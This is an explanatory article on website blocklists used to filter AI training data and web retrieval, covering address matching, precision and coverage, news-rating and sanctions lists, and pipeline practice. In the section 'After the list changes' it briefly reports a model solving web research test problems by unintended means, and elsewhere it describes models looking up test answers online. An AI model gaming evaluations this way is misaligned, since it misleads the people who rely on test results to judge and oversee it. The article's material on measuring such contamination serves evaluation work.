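# Domain and source blocklists for AI training data and web retrieval: what they catch, what they miss and what they remove by mistake

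## What a source blocklist does and how to judge one

A source blocklist is a list of websites whose pages a developer excludes, whatever each page contains. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these lists in two ways. Training filtering removes pages from a model's training text before training begins. Retrieval filtering keeps pages out of what a model searches and reads while it answers a question. Both need only a page's web address, so checking a page takes very little computation. Relying on the address is also a weakness, because an address is only a rough guide to what a page contains and a publisher can change it.

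The French university Toulouse 1 Capitole maintains UT1, a list made up mostly of pornography sites that several training pipelines use. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) took 4.6 million domains (website names) from it. About 4.5 million of these are listed as adult material, some 42,000 as malware and phishing, and 390 as hate and racism. Other lists cover state media, such as Russia's RT, or sites that distribute pirated works. Some AI companies have pledged in the European Union to keep their crawlers off websites that courts or public authorities recognise as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale.

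People who test AI models also use blocklists, to stop models with web access from looking up the test answers. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) blocked Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and accuracy fell by about 15% on the questions whose answers the models had earlier found there.

### Two routes from a web page to an answer

A hypothetical article at `https://news.example.com/local/water-plant.html?ref=home` reports that a town closed its water plant for two days after a flood, gives the right dates and quotes the mayor accurately. It also falsely claims that saboteurs had poisoned the reservoir.

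Collecting training data starts with a crawler, a program that moves from page to page and stores copies. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly releases each hold roughly two billion items, according to *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). Common Crawl's crawler does not run JavaScript, so when a site loads its articles by script, the archive accidentally leaves them out and stores the pages without their text.

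The developer then filters the stored copies. The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) has thirteen filtering stages, and the blocklist is the second. It looks up the site's domain in UT1 and removes the page if the domain matches any category, before any later stage analyses the text. Three more stages search the address for suspicious words. The pipeline then checks the language, the quality of the writing and the amount of repetition, and cuts out stray lines such as menus. After that, it removes duplicates and applies a trained quality classifier, and the surviving text goes into training. Penedo and colleagues checked the address even earlier, before extracting the text from the raw page, because extraction takes far more computing. A developer who runs the crawler can also apply the list before fetching anything, as the European copyright pledge requires.

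The retrieval route begins with a question, such as why the town closed its water plant. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides what follows into two operations. In a search, the model sends a query and receives a ranked list of addresses with snippets. In a visit, it opens and reads some of those pages. The model then writes its answer and cites some of what it found.

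A blocklist can and must act on both searches and page visits. Blocking only visits still lets the model read the search snippet, which may contain the sabotage claim. A model can also find a page's address outside search, for instance in the user's message, so blocking only search results leaves the page open to it. Citations alone don't show whether the blocklist worked, because a blocked publisher may supply part of an answer without being cited. According to OpenAI's documentation, its web search tool offers developers a full list of the addresses a model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations.

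### What a rule can match

The host name in the invented address is `news.example.com`. The registered domain is `example.com`, the part its owner registered. `news` is a subdomain, and the owner can create any number of subdomains without registering them. The path follows the host and here consists of a folder (`/local/`) and a page (`water-plant.html`). The query follows the question mark and often just records where the visitor came from.

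A rule can name any of these levels. Google's *URLs and Hashing* sets out how software checks an address against Safe Browsing, Google's lists of dangerous sites. The software first tidies the address: it puts the host name in lower case, decodes disguised characters and collapses doubled slashes, since otherwise a trivial respelling would escape the list. It then generates shorter versions of the address and looks up each one. For the water plant article there are eight:

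- `news.example.com/local/water-plant.html?ref=home`
- `news.example.com/local/water-plant.html`
- `news.example.com/local/`
- `news.example.com/`
- `example.com/local/water-plant.html?ref=home`
- `example.com/local/water-plant.html`
- `example.com/local/`
- `example.com/`

A match on any of them is enough. A longer address can produce up to thirty versions.

How broad a blocking rule should be depends on who controls the site. A rule for the registered domain covers future articles and new subdomains, which a rule for a single page would miss, so it suits a publisher that runs the whole site. It works badly for a platform shared by many users. *The Public Suffix List* (2020), a guide from ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, uses the example of Tumblr, which gives its many users separate subdomains. A rule for the whole of Tumblr would remove all of them because of one.

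Even finding the registered domain takes some care. In `news.example.com` it is the last two parts of the host name, but in `news.example.co.uk` those parts are `co.uk`, and a rule for that would block a large part of the British web. Registries differ in where they let people register names, and no formula captures the differences, so software relies on the Public Suffix List, a catalogue of the endings under which people can register names. Volunteers at Mozilla maintain it with submissions from registries. The list also includes hosting services such as `github.io`, where many unrelated people keep their sites. Firewalls use it to reject a rule for everything under `github.io` while accepting one for everything under `github.com`. A pipeline that ignores this distinction treats all the sites on `github.io` as one publisher.

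The same entry can also behave differently within one product. According to *Server tools*, Anthropic's documentation for Claude's web tools, an entry for `example.com` covers every subdomain, while an entry for `docs.example.com` covers only that subdomain. An entry with a path, such as `example.com/blog`, blocks the blog in searches but not when the model fetches a page directly.

### Source, text or claim

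An address rule filters pages by their source, while a content filter checks the text of each page using a word list, text matching or a trained classifier. A narrative filter looks for a particular claim or storyline, however it is worded and wherever it appears.

If `example.com` is on the blocklist, the whole article is removed, including the correct flood dates, along with the site's football results. If the domain isn't listed, the article stays, including its sabotage claim. A content filter would probably keep the article either way, because it contains no offensive words and reads like ordinary local news. But a content filter that had a copy of the article to match against could find the same text on another site. A narrative filter for the poisoned reservoir story would catch the article and also a forum post that tells the story in different words. It would then need a way to handle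 a newspaper report that repeats the story in order to deny it.

These units correspond closely to the ways researchers label misinformation. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) distinguishes labels for claims, articles and publishers. There are far fewer publishers than articles, so publisher labels are much easier to obtain, and researchers often use them in place of finer ones. This causes errors, because an article may not fit its publisher's label, and an otherwise factual article may contain one blatant lie. The ratings of NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score news sites on nine criteria, have the same limit. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) points out that the score measures the credibility of the source, not the accuracy of any given article.

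A source blocklist works best where the unwanted material sits on sites that publish little else, as pornography often does but insults and threats do not. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) observe that address lists may reduce the amount of pornography in training data while leaving other offensive text, which appears all over the web. Some leaked test answers sit on dataset hosts, but Wang and colleagues object that matching those hosts' addresses misses forums, question banks and educational sites that carry the same answers. A match also does not prove a leak, since the host may keep questions and answers apart.

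### Coverage, precision and over-blocking

Suppose a collection has 10,000 pages, 200 of which are unwanted. A blocklist removes 150 pages, and 120 of those are unwanted.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted pages | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Other pages | 30 | 9,770 | 9,800 |
| Total | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

Coverage, or recall, is the share of unwanted material that the filter removes, here 120 of 200 pages, or 60%. Precision is the share of removed material that was unwanted, here 120 of 150 pages, or 80%. Over-blocking is the removal of material that the filter was not meant to remove, here the other 30 pages.

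All three numbers are necessary. The 30 over-blocked pages are a fifth of everything removed but only 0.3% of the 9,800 pages worth keeping, so a critic and a defender of the list can both quote a true figure. Overall accuracy, the share of pages the filter handled correctly, is close to useless here, because this filter scores 98.9% and one that removed nothing would score 98%. An average can also hide losses concentrated in particular kinds of text. Arnett and colleagues cite earlier findings that blocking pornography also reduced the amount of LGBTQ+ text and of text in African American English.

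Precision takes much less work to measure than coverage, because a reviewer only has to check the 150 removed pages, while measuring coverage means finding the 80 missed pages among the 9,850 that remain. Wang and colleagues faced this problem when testing a program that detects leaked answers in the text of retrieved pages. On a small test set, they compared its output with human labels for every case and found 83.3% recall and 100% precision. On a larger set, people checked only the cases the program had flagged, so the paper reports 94.85% precision and no recall. A precision figure reported alone is a reason to suspect that nobody checked what got through.

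These figures also all depend on what the developer means by unwanted. Removing the football results on `example.com` counts as over-blocking if the aim is to exclude false claims, but not if the aim is to exclude the whole publisher, perhaps for legal reasons. If the developer defines unwanted pages as all pages on listed sites, precision will be 100% whichever sites are listed, so it cannot be used to judge the list.

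Precision and coverage also depend on whether they are counted by page or by domain. Suppose the 120 rightly removed pages came from 20 small sites with six pages each, and the 30 over-blocked pages all came from one blogging platform. Precision is then 95% by domain (20 of 21) but still 80% by page. Coverage can differ even more. If the 80 missed pages are all on one large site, the list caught 95% of the unwanted domains (20 of 21) but only 60% of the unwanted pages. If each missed page is on its own site, coverage is still 60% by page but only 20% by domain (20 of 100).

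Penedo and colleagues encountered the first of these problems. They ran their list of 4.6 million domains over 832 million pages, inspected every entry that matched more than 4,000 times, and found fewer than 100 domains listed by mistake. These were a negligible share of the entries, but they included blogging platforms and pop culture news sites with thousands of pages each, and they accounted for a significant part of what the list removed. Checking only the entries with the most matches was a sensible use of limited time, though it would have missed small sites listed by mistake.

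Counting blocked pages only approximates how much training data a blocklist removes, because a long page contributes more text than a short one. Developers therefore also count tokens, the word fragments a model processes. For retrieval, a blocklist's effect depends on how often the blocked pages would have been shown to a model. Blocking one page that would have ranked first for a common question may matter more than blocking a thousand that no search returns.

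### After the list changes

A developer can add a domain to a retrieval blocklist today, and tomorrow's searches will leave it out. According to Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, the company found that the model had solved 11 more problems in a web research test by unintended means. Anthropic then updated its blocklist and ran those problems again, and the model still solved eight of them.

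A blocklist cannot remove a source from a model that has already trained on it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the weights hold no web addresses for a blocklist to match. DFRLab argues that only a full and very expensive retraining can remove harmful content from the weights. In its audit, the lab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the opening of a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model continued the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023, before the model's training data ended.

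A site's presence in the archive does not prove that a model was trained on it, since developers filter what they take. DFRLab could not get the same model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site in a Russian influence campaign, although Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 of its pages. This failure is weaker evidence than the RT result, because a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

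Neither kind of filtering can replace the other. If a chatbot's operator blocks RT in web search, the model will no longer find the article about the laboratories on that site, but it can still repeat what it learned from the article in training. Removing RT from the training data does not stop a later search from retrieving the article.

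## Compiling the list: from publishers to web addresses

A developer who decides to exclude a publisher starts with a name, such as RT, but a filter can match only addresses. Somebody has to find every domain the publisher runs, and repeat the search later, because publishers open new sites and abandon old ones. That person also needs criteria for choosing publishers and a policy for sites where only some pages are unwanted. Developers often avoid this work by using a list that someone else compiled for another purpose, so their filters reflect that person's choices and mistakes.

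### Who makes the lists

Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Blacklists UT1* describes UT1, the Toulouse list, as a tool for cybersecurity and risk management. Its categories help network administrators decide which sites people may open, rather than which text a model should learn from. Fabrice Prigent manages the list, and according to Ecosyste.ms' *UT1 Blacklists*, a public copy on the code-sharing site GitHub updates daily from the university's website. A robot finds some of the adult sites, and others come from outside databases and volunteers. In January 2020 the adult category held about 2 million domains, while the copy that Penedo and colleagues used for their 2023 paper held about 4.5 million. Developers who use UT1 should report the date of their copy, because two copies may be very different lists. The 2020 version of the adult category also contained about 68,000 individual addresses, which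 let the maintainers list part of a site without the rest.

Lists of unreliable news sites usually start as ratings. NewsGuard's nine criteria include whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion, according to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*. Researchers commonly treat a site that scores below 60 out of 100 as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website, rates factual reporting on a ten-point scale where a higher number is worse, so a developer who combines its ratings with NewsGuard's has to reverse one of the scales. Ad Fontes Media has at least three analysts score each article it examines. The Iffy index is a ready-made list of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as low in credibility.

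The sizes of the four news lists below are those Lin, Lasser and colleagues could obtain in late 2022 for *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (2023).

| List | What it records | Domains | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| UT1 | Type of site, by category | 4.6 million (copy used in 2023) | Free |
| NewsGuard | Journalistic practice, 0 to 100 | 8,178 | Sold |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | Factual reporting and political bias, separately | 3,216 | Public website |
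| Ad Fontes Media | Reliability and political bias | 283 | Partly free |
| Iffy index | Low credibility only | 1,388 | Free |

The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit organisation founded in 2018, studies how advertising and other income reward harmful content. According to its *Report March 2026* (2026), its mission is to persuade industry and government to stop funding disinformation. A site that advertisers should avoid may still contain text useful for training a model, so a developer would need to check whether the organisation's criteria fit that purpose.

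Official lists come from courts and regulators. They cover sites that an authority has found to break the law, such as piracy sites, and sites that belong to sanctioned broadcasters. These lists carry legal weight, but the authorities can add sites only as fast as their procedures allow.

### How far raters agree

Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings: the four news lists in the table, the scores that eight professional fact-checkers had given to 60 domains, and a set of 4,767 domains that other researchers had compiled from existing lists. They rescaled every set to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and calculated the correlation between each pair, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, which the researchers interpreted as substantial agreement about which sites are better than others. The six sets are not fully independent,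 however. Iffy takes its entries from Media Bias/Fact Check, so agreement between those two adds little evidence.

Raters who rank sites in a similar order can still produce very different blocklists, because a blocklist needs a cut-off. When Lin and colleagues applied NewsGuard's threshold of 0.60 to the other sets of ratings, it put 80% of the fact-checkers' domains on the blocklist but only 29% of Ad Fontes Media's. Much of this gap comes from the choice of sites, since 40 of the fact-checkers' 60 domains were hyperpartisan or fake news sites. But at least eight of the 20 mainstream outlets must also have fallen below the threshold, because 80% of 60 is 48. One was the *Chicago Tribune*, which received 0.58 from the fact-checkers and 0.92 from NewsGuard. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, received 0.03 from the fact-checkers and 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check. A developer who applies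 a borrowed threshold to a new set of ratings should at least check the sites just above and below it.

The sets also cover different sites. Of the 3,216 domains that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated, 1,525 had no NewsGuard score. To fill such gaps, Lin and colleagues used a statistical model to predict the missing scores, then extracted the single measure that best summarised all the sets. This measure accounts for 68% of the variation in the ratings and gives a score to each of 11,520 domains. Anyone can download the scores, but many of them rest partly on predicted ratings. The measure also needs its own cut-off. A threshold of 0.60, for example, would remove both Fox News (0.53) and MSNBC (0.59).

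A simpler check is to use two lists separately. *Current engagement with unreliable sites* ran its analysis with both NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check so that its results would not depend on one organisation's definition of an unreliable site. Before choosing a list, a developer can likewise compare which pages each would remove.

### The charge of political bias

Critics, mostly American conservatives, say the raters mark down right-leaning outlets and that companies that act on the scores take part in censorship. The dispute has reached the US government. On 23 December 2025 the State Department imposed a visa ban on Clare Melford, who heads the Global Disinformation Index. Melford replied in February 2026 that giving advertisers a choice is free-market capitalism, not censorship. In July 2026 a federal court stayed the immigration policy behind the ban.

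Melford's argument rebuts the charge of censorship, but a rater that leaves advertisers free to choose could still score one side unfairly. The Global Disinformation Index says it operates on principles of neutrality, independence and transparency, but this statement of intent isn't evidence that its scores are fair or unfair. Other raters have tried to build safeguards into their methods. Ad Fontes Media chooses analysts with left, right and centre views for each article. Media Bias/Fact Check rates political bias and factual reporting separately, and Iffy ignores the political rating. A developer who wants to exclude inaccurate sites should also use a factual rating that is separate from political bias, because a combined score can penalise an outlet for its opinions.

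Agreement between raters does not settle the dispute because, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, a bias that all the raters share would carry over into their combined score. A lower average for right-leaning sites would not prove bias either, because those sites might publish more false claims. A better test would be to have people check a sample of articles without knowing who published them, and then compare the results with the publishers' ratings.

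Outsiders have trouble running such tests on a commercial list. NewsGuard's database is proprietary, and the company allowed Lin and colleagues to print only five example scores. It also didn't let them publish a combined score that included its ratings, so they left NewsGuard out of the combined score. An AI developer who buys a list on similar terms can't publish it, and a publisher who suspects it is listed can't check.

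### Sanctions without a list of addresses

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Union banned RT, Sputnik and later other Russian state media. Internet providers in member states have to block these outlets' websites, but the EU's sanctions documents name the outlets without listing their domains.

In *Holding the line* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that tracks extremism and disinformation, tried to work out what the providers should have been blocking. It counted 26 sanctioned media entities as of 1 June 2025 and connected 58 domains with them. It describes these domains as a sample because no definitive list existed to check against. The count also depends on what is treated as one domain. ISD's figures on social media links treat `rt.com` and `actualidad.rt.com`, RT's Spanish edition, as two domains, though a single rule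 for `rt.com` would cover both.

The analysts then tested the three largest internet providers in each of six countries. Before a browser opens a website, it has a server called a resolver translate the domain into a numerical address. Providers usually block a site by setting their own resolvers not to translate its domain. The analysts sent 1,044 requests, one for each domain through each provider, and the providers blocked 247 of them, or 24%.

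| Country | Domains blocked, of 58, by the three largest providers |
|---|---|
| Germany | 25 to 33 each |
| France | 14 to 28 each |
| Italy | More than two-thirds at one provider, none at the other two |
| Czech Republic | 17 at the strictest provider |
| Poland | No more than 9 each |
| Slovakia | None |

Results also varied by domain. Nine of the 18 providers blocked `rt.com` and eight blocked `ria.ru`, but only one blocked `sputnikglobe.com`. ISD suggests that providers may hear late about new sanctions, may not know which domains belong to an outlet, or may fail to update all their resolvers. Late notice is an unlikely explanation for the Sputnik result, because Sputnik was among the first outlets that the EU banned. It is more plausible that providers didn't know the domain was Sputnik's. No provider gave access to `voiceofeurope.com`, and the analysts concluded that the site had probably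 closed. A test that counts unreachable sites should exclude dead ones, because they make the blocklist look more effective than it is.

The missing list of addresses was only part of the problem. Slovakia's legal power to block such sites had expired in September 2022, so a complete list would not have been enough there. The test also measured only whether providers had set up the blocks, not whether users could still reach the sites. When the analysts sent five requests for `lenta.ru` through a German provider without requiring the use of that provider's own resolvers, three were blocked. The other two went to a resolver owned by a Russian company, which returned the address.

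ISD recommends that the European Commission publish and maintain a list of the domains. Until the Commission does, an AI developer who wants to exclude the same outlets has to repeat the group's research. Starting with the largest sites makes sense, because ten of the 58 domains had between one and ten million monthly visitors, while thirteen had fewer than a thousand.

### Merging other people's lists

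Dutch internet providers could face prosecution for failing to block the sanctioned sites, but their government would not tell them which domains to block. NLconnect, their trade association, therefore merged the lists from regulators in Germany, Austria, Estonia, Finland and Lithuania into a single list of 796 domains. TorrentFreak's *EU Ban on Russian War Propaganda Misfires* found that it included RT and Sputnik, but also Weibo, a Chinese social network with hundreds of millions of daily users, and ShareChat, a large Indian one. The list also contained Streema, an American portal for online radio stations, and several services that sell pirated television.

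Most of the odd entries appeared on the Lithuanian regulator's list, which also includes torrent sites. The regulator may have blocked a few of them for another legal reason. If so, those entries were correct on the original list and became errors when NLconnect copied them into a list of sanctioned media. NLconnect removed duplicates but did not check whether each domain belonged there, and it acknowledged that the list might block too much.

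Merging lists tends to accumulate errors faster than correct entries. Suppose five regulators each list 100 domains, 90 correctly and 10 by mistake. If they all found the same 90 but made different mistakes, the merged list has 140 domains, of which 50 are wrong. Precision has dropped from 90% to 64%, and coverage has not improved. In practice, merging usually raises coverage, because some regulators find domains that others miss. But the best-known domains are likely to be on every list, so each adds only one entry once duplicates are removed, while a mistake made by only one regulator also adds an entry.

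One remedy is to accept a domain only if two regulators list it. In the example this would remove all 50 mistakes, though in practice it would also discard any site that belongs on the list but that only one regulator had found. It works poorly if the regulators copy from one another, because two entries may then rest on a single judgement. A compiler can instead send domains listed by only one regulator to human review. Either method requires a record of where each entry came from, which is also useful for handling complaints, as the Dutch case showed. When TorrentFreak asked Ziggo, one of the country's largest providers, why it was blocking ShareChat and Weibo, Ziggo referred the question to NLconnect, which referred it to the Lithuanian regulator. The regulator did not answer.

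Freedom, a smaller provider that emphasises privacy, refused to use the list. It objected that regulators interpret the same sanctions differently, so a merged list follows no consistent standard. It also considered the Lithuanian interpretation very broad. Freedom compiled its own list and was considering the German regulator's, which it regarded as legally sounder. As a result, customers of different Dutch providers could visit different websites under the same European law.

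Weibo and Streema are mixed sites, where a few accounts or radio feeds may come from sanctioned outlets but the rest do not. TorrentFreak argues that providers should block only the addresses of those accounts and feeds. A provider that blocks through its resolvers can't do this, since a resolver receives only the domain, but an AI developer usually has the full address of every page. The developer could list the folder for a single account and keep the rest of the platform. This takes more upkeep, because an account holder can open another account in minutes. A reasonable compromise is to require a human decision before listing a whole platform. Lin and colleagues also treated platforms separately, leaving YouTube, Facebook, Medium, WordPress and eight other domains out of their comparison because these are not normally considered news sites.

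### The European list of piracy sites

The EU has promised AI developers an official list for another purpose. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, names 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta did not sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

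The copyright chapter's pledge to keep crawlers off piracy sites covers only sites that a court or public authority in the European Economic Area has recognised as piracy sites by the time of crawling. A ruling next year therefore does not oblige a company to delete what it collects today. An earlier version, the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), called only for reasonable efforts, and only against domains with no substantial legitimate uses. The final text drops both qualifications, which makes the pledge firmer but removes the explicit test for mixed sites. The authorities that compile the lists now decide whether those sites count as piracy sites.

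The requirement for official recognition limits coverage. Rättighetsalliansen, a Swedish rights holders' group, objected in its response, *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, that AI companies could go on scraping every pirate site that no court or authority had yet recognised. According to Mann (2026), in *Report reveals prevalence of rogue website advertising*, a monitoring exercise for the EU's Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) examined 5,671 infringing websites and classed 37% as illegal. The monitors had verified that the rest infringed too, but national authorities had not ruled on them. If the same proportions held for the infringing sites a crawler visits, a perfectly applied official list would miss almost two-thirds of them. This estimate is rough because the sites were chosen to study advertising, and the exercise also covered Britain and the United States.

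Data can also reach a developer without passing through its crawler. Open Future's *Is Web Scraping the Only Copyright Concern for AI?* pointed out that the third draft applied only to web crawling, not to material a company obtained in other ways. The final version is also limited to crawlers that a company runs or has others run on its behalf, which arguably leaves out a company that downloads Common Crawl. General copyright law still applies to such data.

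To make the promise workable, the code says that an EU website will carry a regularly updated list of links to the national lists of piracy sites. *GenAI and copyright*, a presentation by an EUIPO official (Temmink, 2025), described this as still a plan in November 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission's page about the code contained the three chapters and the signatories' names but did not mention the list of links. It is unclear whether that list has appeared since, so a developer in late 2026 may have to collect the national lists directly from each country's authorities.

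Even once the page of links appears, each company will have to merge the national lists itself, as NLconnect did. The lists may also vary in quality. In *The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation*, Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith (2026) found that website blocking in the EU carries a substantial risk of harmful side effects, and criticised several recent national measures against piracy as burdensome and not fully effective. For 2026, EUIPO planned to explore a single database combining the lists of infringing sites. Companies would no longer need to merge the lists themselves, but the database's makers would still have to decide whether to check the entries.

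### Listing allowed sites instead

A developer can instead admit only the sites on a list. Such an allowlist keeps an unknown site out until someone has reviewed it, whereas a blocklist lets it in. The difference matters for obscure sites. For their comparison, Lin and colleagues gave the top score of 1 to every domain missing from the Iffy index, including `whatdoesitmean.com`, which the fact-checkers had given the lowest possible score. A pipeline that relied on Iffy alone would have accepted that site. An allowlist also stops a publisher from getting back in by moving to a new address.

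Allowlists over-block on a very large scale. Lin and colleagues believed their 11,520 domains to be the most comprehensive set of news ratings available, but UT1 lists about 400 times as many domains for exclusion alone. Nobody has rated most of the web's school pages, hobby forums and small company sites, and a training set built from an allowlist of news publishers would exclude them all. Allowlists are more practical for retrieval on a narrow subject. An assistant that answers questions about vaccines, for example, might need only a few dozen health agencies and medical journals. Someone still has to choose those sites and review them from time to time, because a domain can change owners.

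For copyright, the nearest thing to an official allowlist is Agorateka, a network of national portals that direct people to legal music, films and books. It reached all 27 EU member states in April 2026, according to EUIPO's *Agorateka network now covers all 27 EU Member States* (2026). But the portals are for consumers, and a site that can legally show a film to its customers may not have agreed to let an AI company copy it. European law lets rights holders opt their works out of text and data mining, so a developer would still have to check each site for an opt-out.

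## Applying a list to training data

Applying a list to a crawl takes six steps: standardizing each page's address, finding its registered domain, looking that domain up in the list, searching the address for suspicious words, logging every removal and inspecting the largest removals. Software handles the first five steps, and people do the last. Researchers report on this inspection less often, but it is how many of a list's mistakes are found.

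### Looking up the address

The pipeline in *FLUX*, from March 2026, for example, first reads each page's address from the crawl record, the entry in which Common Crawl stores the raw page with details of the download. At this stage, the software drops records it cannot read and leaves them out of all the removal counts. Developers should count these records too, because otherwise nobody can check that the pages kept and removed add up to the pages that went in.

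The pipeline then looks for the page's registered domain in UT1. Software normally holds such a list in a hash table, where a lookup takes about as long with four million entries as with four hundred. The match has to be exact, so the list's entries need the same cleanup as the page addresses. An entry written as `www.example.com` will never match a page address that the software has reduced to `example.com`.

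Looking up only the registered domain misses list entries for subdomains. Suppose the list includes `badblog.example.com`, one blog on a shared platform. The software reduces the address of every page on that blog to `example.com`, finds no such entry and keeps the page. Shortening the entry to `example.com` would remove the whole platform. A safer method is to look up the full host name, then drop one part at a time from the left and repeat the lookup until only the registered domain remains, much as Google's Safe Browsing check does. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2022) explains that UT1 also supplies some URLs in separate files, so that users can block parts of a site such as a social network. A lookup by domain alone ignores those files.

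The developer also has to choose categories. Penedo and colleagues took ten from UT1, including gambling (1,365 sites) and file hosting (909 sites), which they expected to contain mostly spam or unstructured text. FLUX's rule rejects a domain that appears in any category. UT1 has a category for blogs, so a developer who applied that rule to the entire list would delete a lot of ordinary writing.

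### Searching the address for words

A blocklist contains only sites that somebody has found, but a new pornography site often has a name that indicates its content. Penedo and colleagues therefore wrote three lists of words to look for in page addresses. A word on the strict list removes a page if it appears anywhere in the address, even split by dots or hyphens to avoid detection. One word from the hard list, such as "porn", is also enough, but it must appear as a whole word. Words on the soft list, such as "webcam" and "escort", remove a page only if there are at least two matches.

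These distinctions prevent some false matches. The team left "ass" off the strict list because "massachusetts" contains it, and the two-word requirement avoids removing medical and legal pages whose addresses contain only one suspicious word. The team searched addresses partly because word lists applied to page text had removed too many medical and legal pages.

*FLUX* uses the same three names but gives two of them different meanings. Its strict words must stand alone between hyphens or dots, while its hard words match anywhere. If a developer copied the hard list from the older pipeline into the newer one, terms meant to match only as whole words would also match inside harmless words.

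FLUX reports these removals from a sample of Common Crawl:

| Stage | Pages removed | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Domain found in UT1 | 12,057 | 0.26% |
| Strict words, standing alone | 343 | 0.01% |
| Hard words, anywhere in the address | 2,545 | 0.06% |
| Soft words, at least two | 396 | 0.01% |

The word rules ran after the UT1 lookup, so the 3,284 pages they removed had already passed it. That count is about a fifth of the 15,341 pages removed by address. If most of the 3,284 were pornographic, UT1 had missed a substantial amount of the material it is best known for listing.

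The percentages should be treated with caution. FLUX reports a total input of 424.9 billion tokens. The 16.75 million tokens removed by UT1 would be only 0.004% of that, but a share of 0.26% implies a total of about 6.4 billion. The most likely explanation is that the counts for the address stages come from a smaller sample than the rest.

Word rules are much less useful against propaganda, because a propaganda site's address usually looks like that of any other news site.

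### Comparing removal rates

Published removal rates range from well under 1% to almost 7%, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted and at which stage of filtering. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, built a German dataset and applied the UT1 blocklist after their language and quality filters. In one release of Common Crawl, those filters had cut 2.3 billion pages to 3.7 million. UT1 then removed 42,578 pages, or 1.14% of those remaining but about 0.002% of the release.

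*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes a pipeline that first filters pages by searching their addresses for banned words. This step removed 2.3 billion of 252.6 billion pages. In *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024), Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues combined the UT1 blocklist with their own criteria and removed far more.

| Pipeline | Address filter | Pages or tokens affected |
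|---|---|---|
| Abadji and colleagues | UT1's adult category, on French pages | 0.06% of pages |
| *FLUX* | UT1, before other filters | 0.26% of tokens |
| Penedo and colleagues | Ten UT1 categories, before other filters | 0.73% of pages |
| *Olmo 3* | Word rules, before other filters | 0.9% of pages |
| Gold and colleagues | UT1, after language and quality filters | 1.14% of pages |
| Okazaki and colleagues | UT1 and other criteria, after quality filters and deduplication | 6.7% of pages |

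A developer who wants to compare a new list with these figures should therefore report how many pages the list removed, how many entered that stage and how many were in the original crawl.

Checking addresses against a list takes little computing at any stage of processing. In *Olmo 3*, the address filters took 1.68% of the processing time, compared with 14.3% for the filter that picks out English. Running the check before text extraction saves only a little computing, because a list that matches 1% of pages reduces the work of extraction by about 1%.

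When filters check each page on its own, their order doesn't affect which pages remain, only how many pages each one removes. Deduplication is an exception. Okazaki and colleagues removed duplicates first, keeping the most recently crawled copy, and then applied their blocklist. Suppose a listed site and an unlisted newspaper both carried the same agency report, and the listed site's copy was crawled more recently. Deduplication would delete the newspaper's copy, and the blocklist would then delete the other one. Applying the blocklist first would have kept the newspaper's copy.

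### Logging removals and keeping them reversible

For each removed page, a useful log records the address, the entry or word that matched, the category, the date of the list and the number of tokens. It should also record why the entry is on the list, because developers block some sites for reasons unrelated to harm. Penedo and colleagues blocked Wikipedia, Reddit and GitHub so that other researchers could combine their dataset with collections that already included those sites. Anyone who reused the complete list without knowing this would remove all three sites from their own data.

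Some teams label matching pages instead of deleting them. Abadji and colleagues did this with UT1's adult category, so users of their dataset could decide whether to remove the pages. RedPajama, another public web dataset, also carries labels based on UT1. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) describes using those labels to drop pages from the training data for a French and English model. Labels let a developer reverse a mistake without processing the crawl again, and make it easy to train small models with and without the listed pages. But they reflect the list as it stood when the dataset was built, so a later user who wants to include recent additions has to look up the addresses again.

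### Inspecting the largest removals

The 2023 audit by Penedo and colleagues is still a good model for checking a borrowed list. Their list matched 6.04 million of the 832 million pages they checked, or 0.73%. Matches per entry ranged from one page to about 79,000. The team only had to review entries that passed a threshold of 4,000 matches. There can have been at most 1,510 of these (6.04 million divided by 4,000), or about 0.03% of the list's 4.6 million entries.

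The team wrongly listed fewer than 100 domains but did not give an exact number for the pages lost to them. If there were 50, each with more than 4,000 matches, they accounted for over 200,000 pages, or roughly 3% or more of everything removed, while making up about 0.001% of the entries. A reviewer who checked a thousand random entries would almost certainly have found none of them.

The team has to measure over-blocking by pages, because wrongly listing the domain with the most pages would remove as many pages as wrongly listing 79,000 sites with one page each. Sorting the log by number of matches would put the domains that account for the most removed pages at the top, and the team could correct any that are wrong by deleting them from the list.

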